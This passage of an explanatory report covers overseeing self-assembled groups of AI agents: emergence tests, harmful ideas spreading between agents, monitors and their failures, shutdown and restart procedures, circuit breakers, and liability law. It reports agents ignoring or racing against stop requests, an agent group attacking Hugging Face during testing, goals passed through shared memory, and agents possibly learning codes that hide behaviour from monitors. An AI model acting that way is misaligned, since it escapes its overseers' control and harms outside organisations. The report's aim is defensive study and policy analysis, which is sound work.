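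If many agents suddenly adopt the same plan, one may have persuaded the rest, or they may have chosen it independently, as copies of a model often do and as Anthropic's game-building agents did. The record can help distinguish the two, because agents with no contact can't have persuaded each other. Agents can also change their minds without showing it in what they write. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports many such changes, though it covers only five networks of 18 to 42 agents. An overseer could look for these changes by periodically copying an agent and asking the copy what it believes and plans to do, which leaves the original undisturbed.

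*SAIGuard* (2026) compares automatic detectors, several of which look for agents that differ from their neighbours. This makes sense if an attacker has taken over one agent, but it could fail badly when most of a group misbehaves. Among the established members of the July board, an agent that refused to join the attack would have been the one that differed.

Finally, the overseer can watch for tasks that the group solves but no member can solve alone. To find them, the overseer has to give the same tasks to single agents with the same budget as the group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups complete and how quickly that limit rises, since a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. This method works only where someone can check the results, and it doesn't show what the group is trying to do.

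### Is the group more than its members?

Solving a hard task is only indirect evidence that a group works as a unit. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposes a more direct test. If a group is more than a collection of individuals, its overall state should help predict what it does next in a way that the separate states of its members do not. Let V be some measure of the whole group and X₁ to Xₙ the states of its n members. The test computes

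S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)],

where I again measures how much one thing reveals about another. If S is positive, the group's state contains information about its future that the members' states don't contain separately.

Suppose two agents each show a red or blue light, and V is the number of red lights. Each light by itself looks like a series of coin tosses, but the two lights always alternate between matching and differing. The current value of V is therefore enough to predict whether they will match next, which is one bit of information. Either light alone provides zero bits, so S = 1 − 0 = 1.

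Now suppose both lights always show the same colour and change together every round. The number of red lights again gives one bit of information about the next number. Each light alone also gives one bit, so S = 1 − 2 = −1. These agents are perfectly coordinated and still get a negative score. A low score doesn't rule out coordination, especially among copies of one model that act in lockstep.

Riedl applied the test to a guessing game played by groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to find different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think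 about what the others might do.

Taken together, the groups in all three conditions scored higher than chance would explain. A related measure of how well sets of three agents predict the group's next error was clearly above zero only for groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a way to test claims that a group is greater than the sum of its parts, which people often infer from good performance alone. In this game, the three kinds of group succeeded about equally often. But Riedl found that groups performed better when their members were aligned on the goal and also contributed different things, and that neither was enough alone.

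The test is not ready to serve as an alarm. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 5% would pass by chance alone. The pooled data support Riedl's conclusion about groups in general, but an overseer couldn't use the test to identify which group to worry about. The test also requires a suitable V, which is easy to find in a guessing game and much harder to find in a company. Riedl studied a single task, and the related measures cover only two or three agents at a time. Even a group that passes may be doing excellent and harmless work.

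### How ideas spread between agents

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats the July message board as a case of cultural evolution, in which agents passed goals and skills to agents in other test runs. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose tracking such a process by measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour. They have not yet tested these measures, but the second would have shown the sudden rise in participation in the July attack.

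*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to win the others over to a cause. The researchers used an AI to make these instructions more persuasive over many rounds. Harmless causes, such as the welfare of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass them on.

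In the second experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then kept no memory of the conversation beyond what they had written to files. Some ideas survived ten meetings, but others changed. A message about American dominance turned into one about the type of computer the agents ran on. A monitor that searched for the original wording would have missed the changed version.

If each agent carrying an idea meets m new agents and passes the idea to each with probability p, the number of carriers multiplies by about pm in each generation, so the idea tends to die out when pm is below 1. Agents that had stored an idea in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in another file. With three meetings each, ten carriers with the idea in their standing instructions would lead to about 122 new carriers in the fifth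 generation, while ten with it in another file would probably lead to none. An overseer should therefore watch changes to agents' standing instructions especially closely.

This spread is currently easy to reduce. A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to the agents' instructions, stopped almost all transmission, even after the researchers tried to evolve ideas that could get past it. Some warned agents persuaded agents carrying an idea to delete it. Agents that had a task to do were also less likely to spread ideas, mostly because the work distracted them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited, and they found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

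Anderson suggests that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents. It took no elaborate message to win over the July agents, because the board offered help with the tasks they were stuck on. Having a task protects agents much less from an idea that helps them with that task.

Notes left for later agents may be harder to deal with. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a harmful goal that it could not carry out, then let an ordinary agent inherit its memory. In the runs they used to compare defences, the second agent carried out the goal 71% of the time. An AI auditor that checked the memory lowered this only to 34%. Removing the memory tool lowered it to 11%; some transmission remained because agents left their notes in ordinary files. The researchers had deliberately made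 the first agent misaligned, and the goal passed on much less often when they described the agent's values instead of stating its goal. Still, a warning about ideas that spread themselves might not help here, since a note only has to contain a request for one action. A record of who wrote each file would at least let an investigator trace the action back to the note.

Agents can influence each other through text that contains nothing suspicious. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) arranged six copies of a small model in a chain and told the first to love a certain three-digit number. They had chosen numbers that, for no obvious reason, made this model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Each agent talked to the next about the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned lions. The first agent named lions about 20 times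 as often as agents in conversations about random numbers did, the second about 6 times as often and the sixth about twice as often.

The choice of number had a tiny effect on truthfulness. The third agent in a chain answered 73.8% of questions correctly when the number was chosen to make it less truthful, and 74.2% when it was chosen to make it more truthful. An agent that had no such conversation scored 78.7%, so talking about any number lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The hidden associations differ between models, so a group of different models would probably pass on less of the bias. For now, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that harmless-looking messages have no effect.

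### Ten harmful messages in a million

Suppose agents send a million messages a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. At three minutes per alert, people would spend about 500 hours a day reviewing them.

The numbers improve if the monitor judges whole episodes, such as everything a cluster of agents wrote about one piece of work. Suppose the million messages form 10,000 episodes of 100 messages, and the ten harmful messages belong to two episodes, five in each. The second row of the table shows the results if the monitor judges episodes with the same error rates as before. In the third row, the original monitor still judges individual messages, but it raises an alert only when it flags at least five in an episode.

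| What triggers an alert | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flagged message | 9 of 10 messages | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| A flagged episode | 1.8 of 2 episodes | 100 | 1.8% |
| Five flagged messages in one episode | 1.6 of 2 episodes | 34 | 4.5% |

An episode takes longer to review than a message, but even at half an hour each, the about 36 alerts in the last row would take 18 hours instead of 500. The five-message rule works because a harmless episode contains one false flag on average and rarely five.

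That calculation assumes false flags are independent, which is optimistic. A harmless discussion of a security flaw might set off the monitor twenty times in one episode. The rule also depends on the harmful messages being in the same episode. If each of the ten were in a different episode, the rule would catch each one less than 2% of the time. The overseer therefore has to group messages by the links in the graph, not just by sender or hour.

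Watching agents one by one can miss harm spread across several of them. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that receive true fragments of information, infer connections between them that don't exist, and pass these connections on as fact. A monitor that checked each original fragment would approve them all.

### Monitors that fail with the agents

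A second monitor could recheck the 10,009 alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real alerts and only 100 of the false ones, so about 7.5% of the remaining alerts are real. If it is a copy that makes the same mistakes, it confirms all 10,009, and the second check adds nothing. Shared mistakes also limit how many missed problems a second monitor can catch, since the common-cause formula applies to monitors as well as code reviewers. This supports Anderson's advice to use a monitor from a different model family than the agents, and the second monitor should also differ from the first.

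Bisconti and colleagues point out that a supervising agent built on the same kind of model as the agents it supervises may inherit their biases or become part of their feedback loops, and that several supervisors may conform to one another. Because a monitor has to read the agents' messages, an argument that persuades the agents may also persuade the monitor. The July investigators faced the same risk with their AI summariser.

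Bisconti and colleagues recommend varied sources of evidence and a clear separation of authority between supervisors. One monitor could read the agents' messages while another sees only the event log, and neither should see the other's verdict before giving its own. Agents should not be able to write to either monitor directly. The monitor that sees only events can't judge what a message means, but nobody can persuade it to ignore a forbidden link.

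Monitoring that relies on text also becomes harder if the agents' language is hard to read, as it already was in many of the July posts. Anderson expects training to add to this, because agents that work in groups under a token limit have a reason to write as briefly as possible. If developers also penalise during training whatever a monitor catches, agents may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. In the worst case, they might develop codes that look like ordinary text.

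Bisconti and colleagues suggest tracking the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs. A company could also give an unrelated model a sample of the agents' messages every week and have it predict what each recipient will do next. If the predictions get steadily worse while the work stays the same, the agents' language is probably becoming harder to read, and the company should rely less on monitors that read it.

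## Stopping the system and restarting it safely

When a monitor raises a real alarm, somebody has to stop the system. With one program on one computer, that means ending a process. A self-assembled system may have delegated work to copies on other companies' machines, left messages in queues, and scheduled jobs for next week. It may also have sent emails that nobody can take back.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an operator can wrongly conclude that an agent's work has stopped. Before the shutdown, the agent queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the job and turn the reservation into a purchase, for example.

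The common standards treat cancellation as a request. Under MCP, the recipient of a cancellation may keep working. A2A has no command that cancels everything, so the operator must list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six popular agent frameworks. In every one, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the cancellation.

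### Asking and forcing

An operator can ask agents to stop or can cut off their means of acting. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared the two methods on the same task, mostly with older models. Only 23% of agents stopped when asked, while all 120 stopped when software outside the agent ended its loop.

Newer models comply much more often. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into 63,000 replayed moments of programming work. They tested seven models, with a tool available for checking the operator's signature. The models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of work. These rates are low for one agent, but if 100 agents each independently ignored the request 3.6% of the time, there would be a 97% chance that at least one kept going.

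When stop requests were unsigned, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one benchmark rose from 0% to 23%. Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible, since anyone could have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake stop requests that the researchers had planted in files, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Operators should therefore sign stop requests, but some agents kept working even after verifying the signature. These experiments also tested agents one at a time, and agents that would each defer alone may not defer as a group.

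Forcing a stop is more reliable than asking the model to stop, because a model can act only through the program that runs it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that revoking a credential or closing a connection works whatever the model writes. But the operator has to control the program or the connection. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems where several organisations share rules, and systems with no common authority. In the last two, a company can stop its own agents and refuse messages from the rest, but needs other people's help to stop the whole group.

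### The order of a shutdown

1. Freeze the creation of agents, including any that scheduled jobs would start.
2. Cut shared channels. Block reading and writing, but don't delete anything yet.
3. Revoke credentials, and have mail servers, payment systems and other services reject any action that relies on the old ones.
4. Trace and stop every descendant, using the record of which agent started which. Pause each agent and copy its memory before ending it.
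5. Preserve the records, including the contents of the channels, where the agents can't change them.
6. Check for survivors.
7. Undo whatever is reversible.
8. Restart in stages.

Both halves of the third step matter. In small tests on one machine, Zhu and Wang scheduled an action and then tried to stop it. The action still went through when they only cancelled the task, and when they withdrew the agent's authority without telling the service that carried out the action. When they did both, the service rejected the action. Some credentials belong to outsiders, who have to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, after investigating the July attack, asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

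Credentials that expire by themselves can stop agents that nobody can reach. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's credentials lapse unless its parent keeps proving that it is running. If they lapse five minutes after the last proof, an orphaned agent has at most five minutes to act. Its subagents might have ten minutes if their credentials lapse only after their parent's do.

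A helper with two owners may rightly keep running when only one of them withdraws. If both withdraw at once, *VERA* (2026) requires the system to consider the two withdrawals together, because either one considered alone would leave the helper running on the other owner's authority.

The check for survivors has to include messages in transit. Two agents can truthfully report that nothing is waiting while a message is on its way between them. If one has sent the other 40 messages and only 39 have been received, the shutdown isn't complete. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A server that doesn't respond counts as indeterminate, however long the silence lasts, and the operator should treat it as a possible survivor.

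Changing the order causes predictable problems. An operator who stops the orchestrator before copying its records may lose the only list of its subagents. Wiping a channel before copying it destroys evidence, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its package service on 6 July. If the operator reverses the agents' actions while some agents are still running, those agents may repeat them. The main exception is when an action is doing serious harm right now, such as a stream of payments. The operator should block that action before doing anything else.

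### Why creation comes first

Suppose each agent starts R others on average. One agent then leads to R in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The expected number is two agents at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. Above R = 1, it grows without limit.

R, the average number of agents each agent starts, depends on how often an agent starts others and how long it runs. If each agent starts another every ten minutes on average and runs for twenty minutes, R is 2. Limiting each agent's run time to nine minutes lowers R to 0.9, so the group should die out even if nobody notices it, provided agents can't extend their own limits. A shared budget also ends the growth eventually.

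Suppose a stop catches 99% of 1,000 agents and the remaining ten double in number every hour. The group is back to 1,000 in about 6.6 hours. A stop that caught 99.9% would leave one agent, which would take about ten hours to grow back to 1,000. Missing a tenth as many agents therefore delays regrowth by less than three and a half hours. A lasting freeze on creating new agents would keep the group at the ten survivors.

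The freeze also determines whether an operator can catch up. An operator who can stop 500 agents an hour would clear 1,000 in two hours after a freeze. Without the freeze, a group of 1,000 that doubles hourly is starting new agents at a rate of nearly 700 an hour, so the operator falls further behind.

A growing group can still die out by luck, which makes small tests misleading. If each agent has a 40% chance of starting three others and otherwise starts none, it starts 1.2 on average (R = 1.2). The chance that the group eventually dies out is 82% if one agent survives the shutdown and 14% if ten do.

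### Stopping the fault and keeping the work

In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far of halting groups of agents. They planted a fault in one agent's output, raised an alarm before or after other agents had begun to use that output, and compared several ways of responding. LangGraph is a widely used framework for building agents, and Airlock is their own system.

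| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: quarantine everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only the harmful routes | 42 of 42 | 100% |

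Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. In ten further runs, affected agents also took undeclared actions and started extra tasks, and cancelling the faulty agent failed every time.

Airlock records which agent has read what, then follows those links forward from the fault. To block only the harmful routes, it can first impose a broad hold, wait for every machine to confirm the hold, and then release the unaffected work. Following the links matters because most of the harm hasn't started when the alarm comes. Of 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented, agents had issued only one, so clearing the queues would have missed the other 75.

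These results come from favourable conditions. In the main comparison, the alarm correctly identified the source of the fault, scripted workers stood in for AI models, and each group had seven agents. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't try to evade the system. With 63 agents, records sometimes reached the central coordinator a minute or more late, and only one of 22 runs had no harmful action after the alarm, though Airlock did report that it couldn't confirm containment. No one appears to have published a test of stopping a large, self-assembled group that is trying to keep going.

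### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It can act while the operator is asleep, and its first response can be mild. A company might use these settings:

| Measured quantity | Threshold | Automatic response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages per minute | Twice the usual peak | Delay every message by ten seconds |
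| New agents per hour | Half the number already running | Freeze creation |
| Spending per hour | The agreed limit | Hold all outside actions for approval |
| Routes between agents meant to be separate | One | Pause every agent connected to either |

Slowing messages gives people time to respond without stopping the work. If agents need 1,000 exchanges in sequence to agree on a plan, they take about 17 minutes at one second per exchange, and about three hours with a ten-second delay added to each.

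A breaker that checks once a minute and wrongly trips on 0.1% of checks will halt the system about 1.4 times a day. Requiring three bad readings in a row would prevent most of these false trips, but fewer if the cause lasts for hours, as a busy morning can. It would also delay a justified trip by two minutes. In that time, a group that doubles every hour grows by about 2%, while one that doubles every minute quadruples.

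An unnecessary halt can do serious harm when people depend on the system. Perez compares agents to a chemical plant, where abruptly cutting the power can cause the release the operator wants to prevent. Stops can also be much broader than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Attackers may deliberately trip a circuit breaker, so the threshold for a full pause should be hard for an outsider to reach.

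### What trading halts achieved

Stock markets have used such rules for decades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, heavy selling and automated trading drove American share prices down within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and the price soon began to recover, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two American market regulators.

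But individual shares were still trading elsewhere, and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from what those securities had been worth moments before. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which they could do only because they had the authority and the records. A short pause worked well in one market but did not protect the markets connected to it.

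In January 2016, a new rule in China halted stock trading for fifteen minutes after a major index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day after it fell 7%. On 7 January the market hit the first limit within fifteen minutes of opening, and hit the second almost immediately after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a mathematical model to explain how the prospect of a halt can make one more likely. Traders who fear being unable to sell later sell sooner, which pushes the price toward the threshold. The model shows that this can happen, but not how much of the fall in China it caused.

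Agents may also rush when they expect a halt. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, when asked to stop because the token budget was nearly gone, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A breaker should therefore freeze the most dangerous actions without a countdown. Traders can use a pause to find new information or new buyers, but agents that resume with the same instructions and memory will probably repeat what they did, so pausing them is useful mainly if people change something before they resume.

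### When only part of the system stops

When one component is halted, others can wait forever for its output or carry on without it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent can cancel a subtask, and later subtasks then proceed as if it had finished. Unless the manager changes the plan, the final step may receive a cancellation notice instead of data. In the earlier example of a financial report, stopping the agent that parses company filings could leave the next agent computing trends without the figures it needs.

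Markets have had the same problem. On 24 August 2015, many American shares opened late or stopped trading, which made it hard to value the funds that held them. Some funds then fell much further than their holdings. One remedy for agents is to give information an expiry time, so that an agent refuses to trade on a price more than, say, a minute old.

Time limits prevent endless waiting, but they can cause repeated actions. Khan found that some frameworks report a timeout while the action still runs to completion. If the calling agent then tries again, it could pay a supplier twice. The usual remedy is to give each intended action a unique number and have the payment system ignore any number it has already processed.

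Each component also needs a safe default for when it loses contact. In many chemical plants, valves move to a safe position if the power or the control signal fails. An agent that makes payments should default to paying nothing, but one that controls a hospital's ventilation should hand over to a simpler program that keeps the air moving. Xing and Lin call this reduced service graceful degradation. The defaults should run on equipment that the agents can't alter. Perez cites malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

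The simplest protection is to make actions reversible. A company can archive files instead of deleting them, reserve goods before buying them, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. If the agents send 100 emails a minute and a monitor needs six minutes to detect a problem, the delay keeps 600 emails from reaching customers.

### Rollback and restart

Rolling a system back restores its own files and memory but does not undo its actions in the outside world. When Zhan and colleagues had LangGraph return to a checkpoint from before a fault, it repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. Khan saw the same design run some actions twice when it resumed, while three other frameworks avoided this by saving the results of completed steps. So before a restart, the operator should compare the agents' records with those of the bank, the mail server and any other service they used, and mark which actions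 have already happened.

A system's memory can stay corrupted even after its wrong actions are blocked. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a home assistant had already read a corrupted schedule when the alarm came. Airlock blocked every wrong command to the lamps, but the assistant's answers were all still wrong because the schedule remained in its memory. The operator has to restore a copy of the memory from before the fault, and loses any useful work the assistant has done since then unless someone can separate it out.

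The restart should begin with a few agents that have new credentials, clean memory and no outside access. The operator can then restore shared channels, permissions and the number of agents one step at a time, so that the latest change is the likely cause of any new problem. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in a broadly similar way. It trained a filter to block the technique that had prompted the government's order, restored access in stages, and reopened the model worldwide on 1 July. The law rarely requires such plans. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

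The operator should first fix whatever led to the shutdown, then run each stage of the restart for longer than the problem first took to appear. After OpenAI restarted its tests in July, the agents' new channel took about a day to appear, so a one-hour trial would probably have missed it. The services should also keep recording every attempt to use the old credentials, because an attempt after the restart may come from an agent that survived the shutdown.

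## Deciding who answers for what the system does

Once the agents have stopped, the people they harmed will want to know who has to pay and who can prevent a repeat. In the July case every agent belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face knew whom to ask once it learned where the attack came from. When agents from several companies assemble themselves into a system, the harm may trace back to a model developer, a tool maker, several companies that deployed agents and the users who gave them tasks, none of whom chose the arrangement that caused it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this *problem of many hands* in 1980, describing how so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

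### A wrong dose from three firms

Suppose a home-care company has an agent that arranges prescriptions. One patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug that is taken once a week and can be fatal if taken daily. The company's agent searches a directory and picks a second firm's summarising agent, which turns doctors' notes into lists of drugs and doses, and a pharmacy's ordering agent. The summary gives the drug and the dose but leaves out "weekly", because the second firm promises only drugs and doses. The pharmacy's agent treats a dose with no stated frequency as daily, as its documentation explains. The patient takes the drug every day and ends up in hospital, at a cost of $90,000.

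Each of the three agents did what its owner advertised, and the harm would not have happened without all of them. Nobody at any of the firms had seen the summariser and the ordering agent work together. Asking who caused the harm doesn't help much, since all of them did, so courts or lawmakers have to decide which of them pays.

Under *fault* liability, the patient has to prove that a firm took less than reasonable care. A well-known American test, from the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the chance of this accident was 10%, so the expected harm was $9,000, and the pharmacy could have prevented it for $1,000 by making frequency a required field. The pharmacy was careless by Hand's test. But it will reply that it couldn't have known the chance was 10%, because until then its customers had left out the frequency only when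 they meant daily. If the court accepts this, and also that the care company could rely on the directory's checks, the patient may get nothing.

Under *strict* liability, a firm pays for harm its agent helps to cause, even if the firm was careful. If the firms are jointly liable, the patient can collect the full $90,000 from any of them, and that firm can then recover the others' shares. This compensates the patient, but the summariser's owner has to pay even though, as far as it can tell, its product worked.

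A third rule puts liability on whoever connected the parts. The care company's agent chose both helpers, so the care company pays. The rule is easy to apply here, but if the summariser had recruited the pharmacy's agent, the summariser's owner would also be liable. The directory's operator might be liable too if it had recommended the pair.

The rules also differ in which firms they give a reason to prevent the accident. Suppose the care company's only precaution is to have a pharmacist check every new combination, at a cost of $20,000. If it alone is liable, it will prefer to accept the expected $9,000 loss, and the pharmacy has no reason to spend $1,000 on the field. If the three firms share the cost equally, the pharmacy expects to pay $3,000, so it adds the field. But with ten firms, its share falls to $900, which is less than the field costs, so it doesn't add it.

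| Rule | Who pays the $90,000 | Does the pharmacy add the field? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Any firm the court finds careless, possibly none | Only if it expects to lose in court |
| Strict liability in equal shares | All three firms, $30,000 each | Yes with three firms, no with ten |
| Liability on the connector | The care company | No |

A court could instead give the largest share to whichever firm could have fixed the problem most cheaply, but it would first have to identify that firm. In an ordinary supply chain, the care company could also use its contract to require the pharmacy to include the field. But agents that find each other through a directory may never negotiate such a term.

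### Owners, platforms and insurers

None of these rules helps if the patient can't find a defendant or the defendant can't pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner, which would help the patient find a defendant. It would have helped less in July, because the attackers used credentials that Hugging Face's own users had exposed. A register of owners is useful only if services also refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Even then, the owner may be a company with $100 in the bank, set up to hold a single agent, and the register doesn't determine how three owners should divide the damages.

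Another option is to hold the operator of the shared platform responsible. In the example, only the directory's operator had easy access to both agents' descriptions. A directory of 2,000 helpers contains about two million pairs, so checking them automatically at one second each would take about 23 days. No single customer would pay for that, but an operator could spread the cost over all of them. But a liable operator may turn away small or unusual firms, and agents on the open internet may have no operator at all. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons.

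Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if nobody could work out who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues want premiums to rise with the risk of an agent's role, and expect insurers to refuse to cover agents with poor controls. Compulsory insurance works for cars because accidents are mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. Losses average $10 million a year, and if they are independent, the total exceeds $20 million in less than 0.2% of years. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but insurers face $1 billion in claims in about one year in 100 and none in the others. Insurers are already wary of covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered them optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI from general business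 policies. A compulsory scheme would probably need a limit on each insurer's losses and a public fund to cover losses above it.

### Could the group itself answer?

In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, Christian List describes "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. Companies offer a way to fill them. Even if no employee, manager or director is liable, the company is, and it can pay compensation. Some countries also hold companies criminally liable. List calls this a template for AI but doesn't suggest that all of it carries over. Tomašev and colleagues are more confident. They take the precedent as a sign that the problem is tractable if lawyers and engineers build similar structures for groups of agents.

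List also raises the main difficulty, which is how to punish such a group. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of agents may have none. That could change if the law lets agents own things. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for corporations run by AI.

Critics of legal personhood for AI think it would mostly protect the people behind the AI from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that owners could use an artificial person as a shield and leave victims with nobody worth suing. The prescription case supports them. Its three agents worked together for perhaps a minute and owned nothing, so a judgment against the group would be worthless. If the group's liability replaced the firms', the patient would be worse off.

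The July group is a better candidate for a group agent. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, compares it to a tribe because of its shared commands and sacrifices. But it had no money either, and only OpenAI could change how the group's members behaved. Group liability makes the most sense as an addition to the owners' liability when a group lasts for months and holds its own funds.

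### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act uses several categories to divide responsibility. A *model* is the underlying AI, and a *system* is a product that runs on it, such as the pharmacy's ordering agent. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. In the example, the summariser's owner and the pharmacy are providers, and the care company is a deployer of both their systems.

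The combination is harder to classify. It may be a new system with the care company as its provider, since the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must state its purpose and assess it before anyone uses it, which nobody can do for a combination that an agent assembles at 10:04 and dissolves at 10:05.

The Act is easier to apply to July's events, because one company was the provider of every model involved. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

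The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies over agents that had broken into other organisations. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's report the same day, so its story is not independent confirmation. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

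Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, since both happened during testing. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could say that it intended a sealed test, and the Commission could reply that the test stopped being sealed when the agents reached Hugging Face. The exemption might apply to most of the attackers, which ran on an unreleased internal model, but not to the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

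A fine would not compensate anyone. The more relevant law for compensation is the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products it may connect to. The patient could therefore argue that the manufacturer of a pharmacy agent on the open market should expect incomplete summaries. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect from any of them. The directive protects only individuals, though, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI and fault but abandoned it in 2025.

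### American law and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on who pays for harm caused by AI agents, so victims depend mostly on state rules about negligence and defective products. The main federal hacking law mostly applies to intentional break-ins, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents' attack. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Lawsuits are a weak substitute for rules if courts must first decide whether anyone is liable.

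California has gone further than most states. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But this rule doesn't determine which of several defendants should pay. California's separate law on frontier models requires safety plans and incident reports, but its sponsors gave up liability provisions to get it passed, as Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

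Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill for independent audits and transparency reports. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.
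- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
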